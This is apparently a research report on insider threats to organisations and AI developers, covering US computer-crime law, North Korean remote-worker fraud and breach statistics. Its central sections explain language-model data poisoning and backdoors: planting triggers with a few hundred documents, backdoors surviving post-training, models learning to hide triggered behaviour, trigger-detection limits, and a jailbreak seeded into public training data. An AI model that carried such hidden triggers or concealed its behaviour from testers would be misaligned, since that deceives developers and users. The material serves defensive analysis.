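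Under this rule, an engineer who copies designs he is entitled to read does not break this part of the act, even if he copies them for a competitor. Neither does an operator who studies plant diagrams he is entitled to see for a foreign intelligence service. Prosecutors have to rely on other laws in such cases, as they did when they charged Ding with stealing trade secrets. An employer that opens sensitive files to its whole staff therefore loses some legal as well as practical protection, because fewer of its files are off limits to staff. The court did not decide whether a written policy is enough to put a file off limits or whether there has to be a technical barrier.

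### The separate offence of causing damage

Lu's conviction did not depend on whether he had exceeded his access. The act separately punishes anyone who knowingly transmits a program, code or command and thereby intentionally causes damage "without authorization" to a protected computer. Practically any computer connected to the internet counts as protected, and damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A first offence generally carries a maximum sentence of ten years if the harm passes certain thresholds, such as a loss of $5,000 within a year.

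The law here requires authorisation for the damage itself, so permission to use the computer is no defence. A federal appeals court made this clear in *United States v. Thomas* (2017). Michael Thomas, who ran computer operations for a Texas software company, deleted files and disabled backups before he resigned. He also arranged for colleagues to lose remote access after he had gone. He argued that he had permission to do damage because his job involved deleting files. The court held that permission to delete some files during maintenance did not authorise him to harm his employer.

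The act also covers attempts, so prosecutors can bring charges before a kill switch is triggered. They would still have to prove that the defendant intended to cause damage. This should be easier when the evidence is code whose only use is to cause damage than when it is a spare account, which an administrator could say he had created for convenience and forgotten.

Prosecutors do not appear to have tested the offence against an employee who subverts an AI model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve an attacker's interests. Sabotage fits the statute fairly well, because a model that performs worse is impaired in the ordinary sense. But a subverted model may pass every performance test and never crash. Prosecutors could argue that its weights are data and that the secret change impaired their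 integrity. The defence could reply that the defendant was employed to train the model, which means changing its weights, and that the model still worked. It could also cite *Van Buren*, where the majority said the act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms such as corrupted files.

The prosecution's argument seems stronger if the change was secret and the developer would never have approved it. *Thomas* suggests that general permission to alter a system does not extend to harming it, and retraining a large model would cost far more than $5,000. Intent would be much harder to prove. Lu gave his code a name containing his initials, but a few altered examples in a training set could pass for a mistake.

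## Hidden behaviour planted in an AI model: the poisoning experiments

Davis Lu's kill switch was ordinary code, and a colleague who read it would have seen that it checked his account. A backdoor in an AI model lies in the weights, billions of numbers that can't be read the way code can. The same program can run a poisoned model and a clean one. Only the weights differ, and no single weight corresponds to a rule such as "misbehave when this phrase appears".

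Data poisoning is the most common method in the research literature, according to Reese and colleagues' report on TrojAI, the US intelligence community's programme on hidden triggers. An attacker adds examples to the training data that pair a trigger with an unwanted response, and training adjusts the weights to reproduce the pairing along with everything else. An attacker with access to the weights can also edit them directly. Banerjee and Aarne consider crude edits fairly easy to detect, because developers save copies of a model throughout training and would notice a sudden drop in performance.

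They worry more about someone replacing the approved model with a poisoned one. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would reveal the swap, but not a backdoor that came from poisoned training data, because the approved model would already contain it. Retraining the model on the same poisoned data would not provide a clean copy for comparison either.

Testing reveals the planted behaviour only if the tester happens to use the trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possible sequences. Trying them all at a million per second would take about 32 years.

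### The 250-document experiment

Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This assumption made large models seem fairly safe, because they train on more text, so an attacker would have to supply more poisoned text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights) from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.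 They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and ran every set-up three times, for a total of 72 models.

The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was meant to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it without further training. They compared the text each model wrote with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

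The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016% of the largest's. If success had depended on that percentage, the largest model would have needed more than 5,000 documents. Larger models may learn from fewer examples, which would offset the poisoned documents' smaller share of the training text.

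Two further experiments produced the same pattern. In one, the researchers resumed training a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished chatbot (trained it further on a small set of examples) to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned ones needed. The chatbot still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and usually refused them when the researchers used a similar phrase instead.

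The largest model in the experiment had 13 billion parameters, and the most capable commercial models are probably much larger. Banerjee and Aarne therefore go beyond the evidence when they take the result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a language model of any size. Souly and colleagues also tested only a few simple behaviours, and left open whether a more complex one, such as an AI agent taking a harmful action in a particular situation, would need more poisoned documents.

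### Whether the behaviour survives later training

After this first stage, called pre-training, a developer puts the model through post-training before releasing it. This means training it further on smaller, more carefully chosen data so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. When they continued to train the German-switching model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

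Other experiments have given conflicting answers. Reese and colleagues describe *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, in which standard safety training failed to remove planted behaviour. Training against the bad behaviour sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger better, and so to hide the behaviour. Hubinger's team did not plant the backdoors during pre-training, but Zhang and colleagues did in another 2024 study that Reese's team summarise. When they poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data, three of the four behaviours they tried measurably survived post-training. The gibberish attack survived even when they poisoned only 0.001% of the data.

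*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) came closer to testing the case that Souly's team had left open. The researchers poisoned pre-training data to plant a hidden behaviour in models meant to become agents that issue computer commands. With the more effective of two poison designs, the behaviour survived three kinds of clean post-training in models of 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. The finished models almost never showed it without the trigger, so ordinary use would probably not have exposed it. However, the poison made up 0.1% of the data, about 600 times the share used for Souly's largest model. The result supports the claim that backdoors can survive later training, but it does not show that 250 documents would be enough to plant one that does.

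*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) provides contrary evidence. The researchers planted a backdoor during fine-tuning by poisoning about 90 examples, 2% of those used to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The trigger then worked more than 90% of the time. A later round of clean training, in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers, disabled the backdoor.

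The two results may be compatible. The clean training in the second experiment covered harmless behaviour, which the backdoor had altered. Clean examples of ordinary computer commands might have less effect on a response that appears only after an unusual trigger. If so, developers cannot assume that post-training removes backdoors in general, but it has a good chance of removing one that alters behaviour they train directly.

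### What internal access adds

Outsiders can try to poison pre-training data because much of it comes from the public web. Banerjee and Aarne call this "spray and pray", because the attacker cannot control whether the text gets through the developer's filters or has the intended effect. Most post-training data comes from private sources, so poisoning it usually requires internal access, except where developers use public datasets or users' ratings of a chatbot's answers. Souly and colleagues add that developers often collect fine-tuning data from contractors, and that an adversary could place someone among them.

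Insiders also have an advantage in timing. An outsider's poison normally enters early and has to survive all the training that follows, but an insider may be able to add poison late, when little clean training remains.

Knowing how the filters work may help an insider even more. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An outsider who needed 250 documents to reach the model would have to publish about 250,000. An insider who knew what the filter missed might need only the 250. The comparison assumes the 250-document result holds for much larger models, but the thousandfold advantage does not depend on the exact number. Developers could reduce this advantage by dividing the work on filters among teams so that few people know the whole system. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that this would slow the work, might make the filters worse and would concentrate power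 in those few people.

Two analysts rate insiders as "moderately likely" to tamper with a model, and states as the most likely. They think legal penalties deter insiders, but that access and knowledge make an attempt more feasible. The categories overlap, because a state can recruit an employee. The analysts single out executives, who can often override security controls, and junior engineers, who work directly on training with less scrutiny. The ratings are based on their judgement, not on a count of incidents.

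Reese and colleagues give no such rating. They describe insider threats as potentially as concerning as external ones, but nearly all the cases they cite are thefts of code or designs, with the alleged sabotage at ByteDance as the exception. They also say that hidden triggers are not currently appearing in the wild. Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks are already occurring, and cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. In 2025 he placed text in public code repositories used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, and the text let users bypass the model's safety rules. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an attack. His published demonstration shows that outsiders can influence a model, but not that hostile states or employees are doing so.

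### How well testers can find a trigger

TrojAI began in 2019. Evaluators gave research teams a mix of clean and tampered models and asked them to identify which were which, keeping the test models secret. One of the two methods that emerged, weight analysis, looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running it. It is fast and works best on small models, particularly when the tester has known clean and tampered models to compare. In larger models, the traces of tampering become too faint to detect this way.

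The second method, trigger inversion, starts from a suspected bad response and works backwards through the model to find an input that would produce it. This avoids trying every possible phrase, and Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method. But it needs much more computing power, and they call traditional detection computationally infeasible for language models because these models accept so many possible inputs. A trigger can also be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation rather than a fixed phrase.

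The detectors' best results came under favourable conditions. In one round with language models, the top four detectors separated clean from tampered models perfectly, but the organisers had included only tampered models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators later tried the same detectors on 12 models with weaker triggers, performance varied widely and at worst was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and detectors in an earlier round with question-answering models had lost little accuracy on weak triggers. Still, an insider might accept a trigger that works only sometimes if it will appear often in the model's input.

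The programme did not cover language models with more than about seven billion parameters. It also found no reliable way to remove a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance, and a developer who tries cannot be certain that the backdoor is gone. A company that finds a backdoor in an expensive model may therefore have to choose between discarding the model and using it under restrictions.

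Better protection of the training data might avoid that choice. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can secretly alter, a second person's approval for changes to datasets, and occasional tests with known bad examples to check that the filters still work. But they cite an experiment in which an AI reviewer failed to remove poisoned examples even after the researchers told it how the attack worked. For a highly sensitive task, a customer could buy models from several developers and use them to check one another, which helps as long as the models were not trained on the same poisoned data.

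### What AI does in operational technology

Most AI in power stations, waterworks and factories is much simpler than a chatbot. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance written with the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from five other countries, describes the main uses. Some controllers run small, pre-trained models that balance loads or recognise unusual readings. Other models detect early signs of faults, predict when a machine will need maintenance or advise operators. These are mostly predictive models trained on measurements. Language models are usually used on the office side, for business processes and for analysing data exported from the plant.

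The agencies say that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because it can invent plausible but false information. They also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision, partly because a problem can grow before anyone notices. People remain responsible for safety, and the plant should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails.

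A person in the loop is a weak safeguard if they accept every recommendation. CISA suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors, or what they can see and hear themselves, to keep them from relying on it too much.

The guidance also favours designs in which the plant sends data to the AI system but the AI system has no permanent connection back to the plant. This makes it harder for an intruder to reach the pumps and switches through the AI system. These designs do not protect against an insider who alters the model, because staff may act on the model's wrong recommendations.

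### A hypothetical case: the grid operator's forecast

Demand forecasting is a useful example because forecasts strongly influence the people who control equipment, even though they don't control it directly. It is not among the uses that CISA lists, and none of the insiders described so far tampered with a forecasting model.

A grid has to match supply to demand at every moment. Its operator forecasts demand, often a day ahead, gets enough power stations ready and keeps some capacity in reserve for errors and breakdowns. Suppose demand on a very cold evening will reach 40,000 megawatts, the forecast's typical error (its standard deviation) is 2%, or 800 megawatts, and the operator keeps 2,000 megawatts in reserve. These figures are invented.

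An employee who maintains the forecasting model alters it so that it predicts 5% too little demand on the coldest evenings and works normally otherwise. For this evening it predicts 38,000 megawatts. The operator prepares that much plus the reserve, 40,000 megawatts in total, and demand uses all of it. If nothing else goes wrong, customers notice nothing. But if a 1,000-megawatt power station then fails, the operator has to find another 1,000 megawatts quickly. It can start fast generators, import electricity or pay large users to consume less. If these are not enough, it has to disconnect some customers.

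So the altered forecast would probably not cause a blackout by itself. It would remove the margin that normally prevents one, but a blackout would still require bad luck or an accomplice. Too high a forecast would be less dangerous, since the operator would mainly waste money on power stations it did not need.

Annual accuracy figures would hardly reveal the change. If it affected five days a year, the typical error for the year would rise from 2% to just under 2.1%. The operator would have to examine errors on cold evenings separately, and even then it could learn of the problem only after the first such evening.

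An independent second forecast could give advance warning. Suppose a different team produces one with a simpler model and its own data, that it is equally accurate, and that the two models' errors are unrelated and normally distributed. The difference between the forecasts then has a standard deviation of about 2.8%. If staff investigate whenever the main forecast is at least 5% below the second one, they will do so on about 14 ordinary days a year and catch the tampering half the time. With a threshold of 3%, they will investigate about once a week and catch it about three times in four. An investigation might take an analyst an hour, so the lower threshold seems worthwhile. In practice both models would probably use similar weather forecasts. Shared weather errors would make the two forecasts agree more closely on ordinary days, making the tampering easier to detect. But if the employee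 could alter data that both models used, the second forecast might be wrong in the same way.

Other checks would cover different parts of the problem:

| Check | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second person approves each change to the model | An unexplained change to code or weights | A harmful change presented as routine retraining |
| A checksum of the model in use | A swapped or edited model | Poison in the data behind the approved version |
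| A protected copy of the original meter readings | Later changes to the training data | Readings that somebody falsified before storage |
| Control-room staff who can override the forecast | A prediction that contradicts similar days in the past | Small errors, or any error if staff always accept the forecast |

Unlike a large language model, a forecasting model is usually small enough to retrain with little computing power, so the operator could have another team rebuild it from the protected readings and compare the two versions' predictions for past cold evenings. A large difference would not prove sabotage, but it would justify withdrawing the model while someone looked for the cause.

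The size of the reserve needs protection too. If a model has been accurate on all but the few days that matter, an operator that sets the reserve from the model's past errors will choose a small one. A different team should set the reserve and make it large enough to cover the loss of a large power station on the same evening as a badly wrong forecast.

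## Access gained by being hired: North Korea's remote workers

Remote hiring lets people apply for jobs under somebody else's name, and a job can give them the access to tamper with a system from inside. North Korea has workers apply this way on a large scale. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026) describes thousands of state-controlled IT workers who seek remote jobs at Western companies, where those who are hired become planted insiders.

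North Korea rejects the accusation. In August 2026, a spokesperson for its foreign ministry said a joint warning by the United States and ten other countries was political, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK (2026).

### How the scheme works

A worker first needs an identity that an employer will accept. Most of the names and addresses workers use belong to real people, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026). Workers buy stolen identities from brokers, forge documents to match, and rent professional networking accounts with years of genuine history from Americans. They then apply for jobs in bulk. The security company Recorded Future found one group that used at least 22 invented personas and sent up to 60 applications a day, according to ITPro's *‘The scale of PurpleDelta’s operation is easy to miss’*. For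 the interview, the worker either appears on video or pays a stand-in.

The employer then posts a laptop to an address in the country where the new employee claims to live. A paid helper there, whom investigators call a facilitator, connects it to the internet and installs remote-access software. Some facilitators instead attach a device that relays the keyboard, screen and mouse, so that someone abroad can use the laptop. Matthew Knoot ran a laptop farm, a home that hosts such laptops, in Nashville. Companies sent him laptops for "Andrew M.", a real American whose identity the conspirators had stolen, but the person doing the work was in China. Google's alert for mismatched locations would not have helped these companies, because the laptops themselves were in Nashville.

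Some workers also redirect equipment by claiming a last-minute move, and others file false police reports of a stolen laptop so that the employer sends a replacement to a farm, according to ITPro's *US raids laptop farms used to funnel $3 million to North Korea*. Workers have recently spread their laptops over more farms, which limits what they lose in a raid.

The FBI says North Korean remote workers increasingly pass their assignments to freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India, Nigeria or neighbouring countries, and pay them a fraction of the salary. An employer could therefore check one person's identity, interview a second, and give its source code to others.

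Wages go into bank accounts that facilitators have opened, sometimes for shell companies, and the money then goes abroad. The North Korean government receives an estimated 85–90% of the revenue. Some workers who were dismissed after their employer discovered the fraud have threatened to publish company data unless the employer pays, and the FBI has also reported death threats against former managers and their families.

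### Companies, money and convictions

American prosecutors have mostly convicted facilitators, since the workers themselves are usually out of reach. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* describes one of the largest cases, which involved 68 stolen identities. Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang's scheme used at least 80 stolen identities, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. The department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* reports the sentences of Knoot and Erick Prince, who supplied supposedly "certified" IT workers through his company. Its *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme* reports that Oleksandr Didenko sold stolen identities.

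| Case | Companies | Money | What the money figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona facilitator | 311 | $17 million | The whole fraud | Sentenced |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | More than $5 million | Revenue for North Korea | 108 and 92 months in prison |
| Prince | More than 64 | About $943,000 | Wages the companies paid | 18 months |
| Knoot | At least 4 | More than $250,000 | Wages the companies paid | 18 months |
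| Didenko | 40 | More than $1.4 million | What he agreed to forfeit | 60 months |
| Ohio indictment, October 2026 | About 70 | More than $3 million | Alleged earnings | 14 people charged, no verdict |

In September 2026 the FBI also searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. The Justice Department announced the searches together with the Ohio indictment, but did not answer when Greig asked whether the two were linked (*Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, 2026). The $3 million therefore does not measure what the Texas farms earned.

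Leaving out Didenko's forfeiture, the cases in the table account for about $26 million over several years. The law firm Baker McKenzie cites an estimate of around $800 million for 2024 alone. If both figures are roughly right, the courts have dealt with only a few per cent of the scheme. However, the $800 million estimate is hard to check. In most of these cases the workers earned between $40,000 and $65,000 per company, and in Prince's only about $15,000. At $50,000 each, $800 million would require some 16,000 jobs in a year. Thousands of workers could fill them by holding several jobs each, but that is far more than anyone has publicly identified. Volz reports in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* that the security company CrowdStrike found an average of two new cases a day in September 2026, and that its head of counter-adversary operations thought these were likely only a small part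 of the total.

The wages are often not the employers' main loss, because they received some work in return. Knoot's victims spent more than $500,000 auditing and repairing their systems, about twice what they had paid the workers.

### AI developers and their suppliers

There is much less evidence about AI companies. The clearest case is part of the Wang scheme. Between January and April 2024, a conspirator abroad used a company laptop to access the files of a defence contractor in California that develops AI-powered equipment. The stolen data included technical information that the contractor had marked as subject to American export controls on military technology. The Justice Department does not say whether this information concerned the AI itself.

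None of the announcements about these cases names a developer of large AI models as a victim. Prosecutors rarely name the companies, so this is only weak evidence that such developers have escaped. The Wangs' victims included many Fortune 500 companies. The group Recorded Future described applied to software and technology firms and got into at least ten organisations, where it recorded internal meetings. But these firms were not necessarily AI developers, so the cases don't establish that AI secrets were stolen.

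North Korean workers may find it easier to get into a company through its suppliers than by being hired directly. Some got jobs through IT staffing firms, and clients' laptops then went to laptop farms without the staffing firms' knowledge. The FBI (2025) warns that companies that outsource IT work are more exposed because they don't do the hiring themselves. An AI developer that interviews its own researchers in person could still give access to its training data to a contractor's remote programmer it has never met.

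### How AI tools help applicants

AI developers have found some of these workers among their own users. Anthropic (2025) reported that North Korean operatives had fraudulently obtained remote jobs by using its model Claude to invent professional backgrounds and pass coding tests, and had then used it to do the work. Some seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude.

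If so, AI has weakened one of the older limits on the scheme, the time needed to train a programmer who could pass as a Western professional. Anthropic sees only how people use its own model, so its report does not show how many workers depend on AI this heavily. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly by the eleven governments, says that many of the workers are highly skilled. Both descriptions may be accurate, since a skilled worker with four jobs would also benefit from an AI assistant.

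Recorded Future observed applicants using AI-generated profile photographs and, during interviews, copying the interviewer's transcribed questions into ChatGPT. They read out the answers, sometimes word for word and occasionally including the mistakes. A fluent answer to a standard technical question is therefore poor evidence of competence. An interviewer might learn more by asking applicants to explain a choice they have just made in their own code, although a good enough AI assistant could help with this too.

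The same tools have made clumsy English in applications less useful to employers as a warning sign. The joint alert still lists it, but adds that language models can now produce convincing profiles.

### Revenue, espionage and sabotage

The evidence that North Korea runs the scheme for money is strong. The government takes a share of the revenue, and the workers have financial targets. Greig (2026), in *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*, reports that the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the leader of a delegation of workers in Russia, whose job was to make sure the workers met their targets. The workers also pass work to cheap freelancers, which makes more sense for a business than for a spy service, since a spy service would not normally want outsiders to see what it was collecting.

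Some workers also steal. HR Dive reported charges, announced in June 2025, that workers took more than $900,000 in cryptocurrency from two companies. Workers can also use the same access for extortion.

Espionage is harder to judge. The FBI says the workers "almost always" take data, mainly because most of them have to record their screens to prove that they are working. The employer loses whatever was on the screen regardless of the motive, but the recordings are not evidence that anyone in Pyongyang chose the target or studied the result. The export-controlled files are better evidence of espionage, because they have an obvious military use. The FBI also says that workers are looking for identities that would let them apply for jobs requiring a US security clearance. The attraction may simply be the pay, but the government checks applicants so closely that these jobs would be an odd choice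 for someone who only wanted a salary.

There is one reported attempt at sabotage. The security company DTEX's *i³ Threat Advisory* describes North Korean workers who, after a blockchain company dismissed them, tried to get back into its main database and run destructive code. They failed because the company had promptly removed their access. DTEX sells software for monitoring staff, and outsiders cannot verify the account because DTEX does not name the company. The account is still plausible, because dismissed workers no longer risk losing their salary if they damage the company's systems.

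None of these sources documents a case of pre-positioning. The lack of known cases is less reassuring than it is for sabotage, because a worker can create a spare account and carry on with his job. North Korea also has hackers with a record of destructive attacks, and DTEX says that one such group is closely associated with the IT workers. The government already controls the workers' earnings, so it could presumably order them to use their access for other purposes. The public evidence therefore supports treating the workers as a current fraud and theft problem that could also become a route to sabotage.

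### Which hiring checks catch an impostor

An impostor has to keep up false claims about his identity and location, which an employer can test. Most of the checks below come from the FBI's July 2025 guidance.

| Check | What it can reveal | How an impostor can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Background check on the name | An invented person, or a criminal record | Use the stolen identity of a real person with a clean record |
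| Calls to former employers and universities | Invented jobs and degrees | Claim only what the identity's owner really did |
| Live video interview | A face that does not match the documents, or AI-generated video | Pay a stand-in |
| Fingerprints or a drug test in person | An applicant who is not in the country | Pay a stand-in |
| Laptop sent only to the address on the identity document | A delivery diverted to a farm | Forge a document with the farm's address |
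| Photographs from the interview compared with later meetings | A different person doing the job | Pay the same stand-in to attend every meeting |
| Bank details compared across staff | Several employees paid into one account | Open a separate account for each identity |

In 2025, fingerprinting seemed one of the strongest of these. By October 2026 the FBI was reporting that facilitators gave fingerprints and urine samples on the workers' behalf. A fingerprint shows only that somebody came to the appointment, unless the employer also confirms that the same person attended the interview and does the work.

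The most useful checks therefore confirm that the same person appears at each stage of hiring. A company could require each new employee to collect the laptop in person, and compare their face with the interview recording and the identity document. It could then check the laptop for remote-control software and devices. The impostor would need one stand-in who resembled the photo on the document and was available for every stage, which would cost much more than hiring a stranger for an hour.

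Suppose this adds $1,000 per recruit in travel and staff time. The Wangs' victims lost roughly $30,000 each in legal fees, repairs and other damage. On those costs alone, the check pays for itself only if at least one recruit in 30 is an impostor, and few employers can have that many. But a developer that could lose research worth $10 million would break even if one recruit in 10,000 were an impostor.

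The FBI warns that aggressive screening carries an unusually high risk of false positives. Many honest remote staff use remote-desktop software or change their address, and a list of banned names may exclude people whose identities the North Korean workers stole. The FBI recommends looking for several signs together before investigating.

### Why the same checks miss an honest recruit

North Korean workers have to lie about their identity because sanctions and UN resolutions prevent companies from hiring them openly. A spy from a country whose citizens can legally take the job could apply under his own name, with a real degree and his own address, and would pass every check in the table.

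In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), industry and government specialists listed vetting people with access to sensitive AI capabilities as a priority, but not among their top ten. Deeper vetting might find an undisclosed payment or a tie to a foreign government, but it would probably have found nothing on someone like Linwei Ding, who seems to have turned against Google only after he joined. For people like him, employers need to keep checking staff after hiring them.

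DTEX's main case shows how quickly an honest recruit can change. A software engineer at a large company missed a promotion. About a month later, shortly before the company cut his team, he wrote a script to delete every user account if his own disappeared. He had asked AI chatbots for help, and the password he needed was in a confidential security report that a junior colleague had let him read. His technical work stayed good throughout, and investigators found the script only in a routine review after he left. The company had received a warning that he might be about to leave, but put his behaviour down to ordinary disappointment over the promotion.

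## How often insiders cause breaches, compared with outsiders

Outsiders cause most recorded data breaches. The largest current count is Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which the American telecoms company compiles from cases supplied by almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and security firms. In the year to October 2025, outsiders caused 88% of breaches and insiders 12%. Most of those insiders had made a mistake, and deliberate misuse of access accounted for only about 3% of all breaches.

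Other studies find that insiders play a much larger role, and surveys by security companies often find that most firms have had an "insider incident". The researchers count different things, so these results contradict each other less than they seem to.

### The main counts

Australia has official figures because businesses and federal agencies covered by its Privacy Act must report any breach of personal information likely to cause serious harm. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) received a record 1,205 reports in 2025, according to OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025* (2026). IDM's *Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs* (2026) gives the causes for the second half of that year. The state of New South Wales runs a separate scheme for its own public bodies, and Information and Privacy Commission NSW's *MNDB Scheme Data Snapshot*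 (2026) gives the results.

The Ponemon Institute, an American research firm, works on two commercial studies. One is *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), which the monitoring company DTEX sponsored. The other is an annual study of breach costs with IBM. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes the sample for the latest edition of the IBM study, and Security Boulevard's *IBM Report Sees Drop in Global Data Breach Costs Except in U.S* (2025) gives the cost of malicious insiders from the previous edition.

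| Study | Period and population | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | November 2024 to October 2025, 145 countries | 22,625 breaches in which data reached someone unauthorised | Outsiders 88%, insiders' errors 8%, deliberate misuse by insiders 3% |
| OAIC, as reported by IDM | July to December 2025, Australia | 670 reported breaches of personal information | Attacks by outsiders 55%, human error 29%, rogue insiders 5% |
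| Information and Privacy Commission NSW | July to December 2025, public bodies in one Australian state | 87 reported breaches, some with several causes | Human error 87%, criminal or malicious attacks by anyone 24% |
| Ponemon Institute, sponsored by DTEX | 2025, 354 organisations that had all had an insider incident | 7,490 incidents, including outsiders' use of stolen credentials | Negligence about 65%, malicious insiders and credential thieves the rest |
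| IBM and Ponemon, as reported by Baker Donelson and Security Boulevard | March 2025 to February 2026, 17 industries | The cost of 602 breaches, not how common each cause is | Malicious insiders cost $4.92 million per breach in the previous edition |

The Australian figure of 55% is calculated by counting every malicious or criminal attack that the OAIC did not attribute to a rogue insider, and may include a few thefts of documents or laptops by staff. The 65% for negligence is calculated from Help Net Security's *The $19.5 million insider risk problem*, which reports 13.8 negligent incidents per organisation per year, or about 4,900 across the sample.

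Verizon and the OAIC collect cases in very different ways, but their figures for the share of breaches caused by deliberate insiders are similar, at 3% and 5%. The Australian share was also about 5% a year earlier, when rogue insiders accounted for 27 of 595 reports in the OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report July to December 2024* (2025). A few per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate of the deliberate insider share of recorded breaches in general.

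Their figures differ much more for mistakes. In Australia in the second half of 2024, the most common human error was sending an email to the wrong recipient, which typically affected one person. The organisation had to report the error if serious harm was likely, but it probably wouldn't have called in the police or a forensics firm. Verizon relies heavily on data from contributors like these, so it presumably sees fewer small mistakes.

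In New South Wales, the shares add up to more than 100% because a breach can have several causes. If a clerk ignores a procedure and a fraudster takes advantage of it, both the mistake and the attack can count as causes. The OAIC instead selects the dominant or most likely source of each breach, so it would count this case only once.

### Who counts as an insider in these figures

Verizon counts employees, contractors, interns and other staff as internal. It counts former employees as external and puts suppliers in a separate category. This report treats former employees who log in through accounts that nobody closed as insiders, so Verizon's 12% is probably a little low.

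The 3% figure for deliberate misuse overstates how many breaches were malicious. It comes from 766 breaches in which insiders knowingly used their access in a way their employer had not approved. The motive was convenience, such as wanting to work from home, in 60% of them. Money was a motive in 33%, and espionage and grudges were each a motive in 4%.

If these percentages hold for all 766 misuse breaches, insiders with a motive other than convenience caused roughly 300, or a little over 1% of all breaches. Espionage would account for about 30. Both numbers are imprecise because Verizon could identify the insider's job in only 89 of the misuse breaches, and its information about motives may be similarly incomplete. An employee collecting files for a competitor would also have good reason to claim that he only wanted to work at home.

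Verizon also found a "human element" in 62% of breaches, meaning that people contributed to them unintentionally, for example by falling for a fraudulent email. This is not the share of breaches that insiders caused, because an outsider can start a breach that an employee unwittingly helps. The figure is therefore compatible with outsiders being responsible for 88% of breaches.

Counting attacks that use stolen credentials makes an even larger difference. *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (Ponemon, 2026) includes attacks by outsiders who steal legitimate users' credentials among insider risks. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* puts these under "outsmarted employees". Under the narrower definition of an insider, these thieves are outsiders.

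Verizon's data allow a rough estimate of how much the insider share of breaches depends on whether credential abuse counts as an insider breach. In those data, 39% of the breaches that did not result from insiders' errors or misuse involved the abuse of credentials at some stage. Reclassifying all of these as insider breaches would raise the insider share from 12% to about 46%.

### Changes over time and between industries

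According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), deliberate misuse made up 8% of breaches in the report's 2024 edition, 7% in 2025 and 3% in 2026. The share due to errors fell from 25% to 12% and then 8%. These declines do not show that staff became more honest and careful at the same rate.

Verizon has gained contributors and now collects far more data in bulk on ransomware, extortion and espionage campaigns. Nearly all of the added cases must be the work of outsiders. If malicious insiders caused 50 of the 1,000 breaches in a dataset, adding 1,000 ransomware cases caused by outsiders would reduce the insiders' share from 5% to 2.5%. Verizon attributes some of the decline in misuse to changes in its contributors and in how well they can detect and report it.

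Ponemon found an average of 21.0 incidents per organisation in its 2018 study and 21.2 in its latest. The total rose from 3,269 to 7,490, but almost all of that increase came from the larger sample, which grew from 156 organisations to 354.

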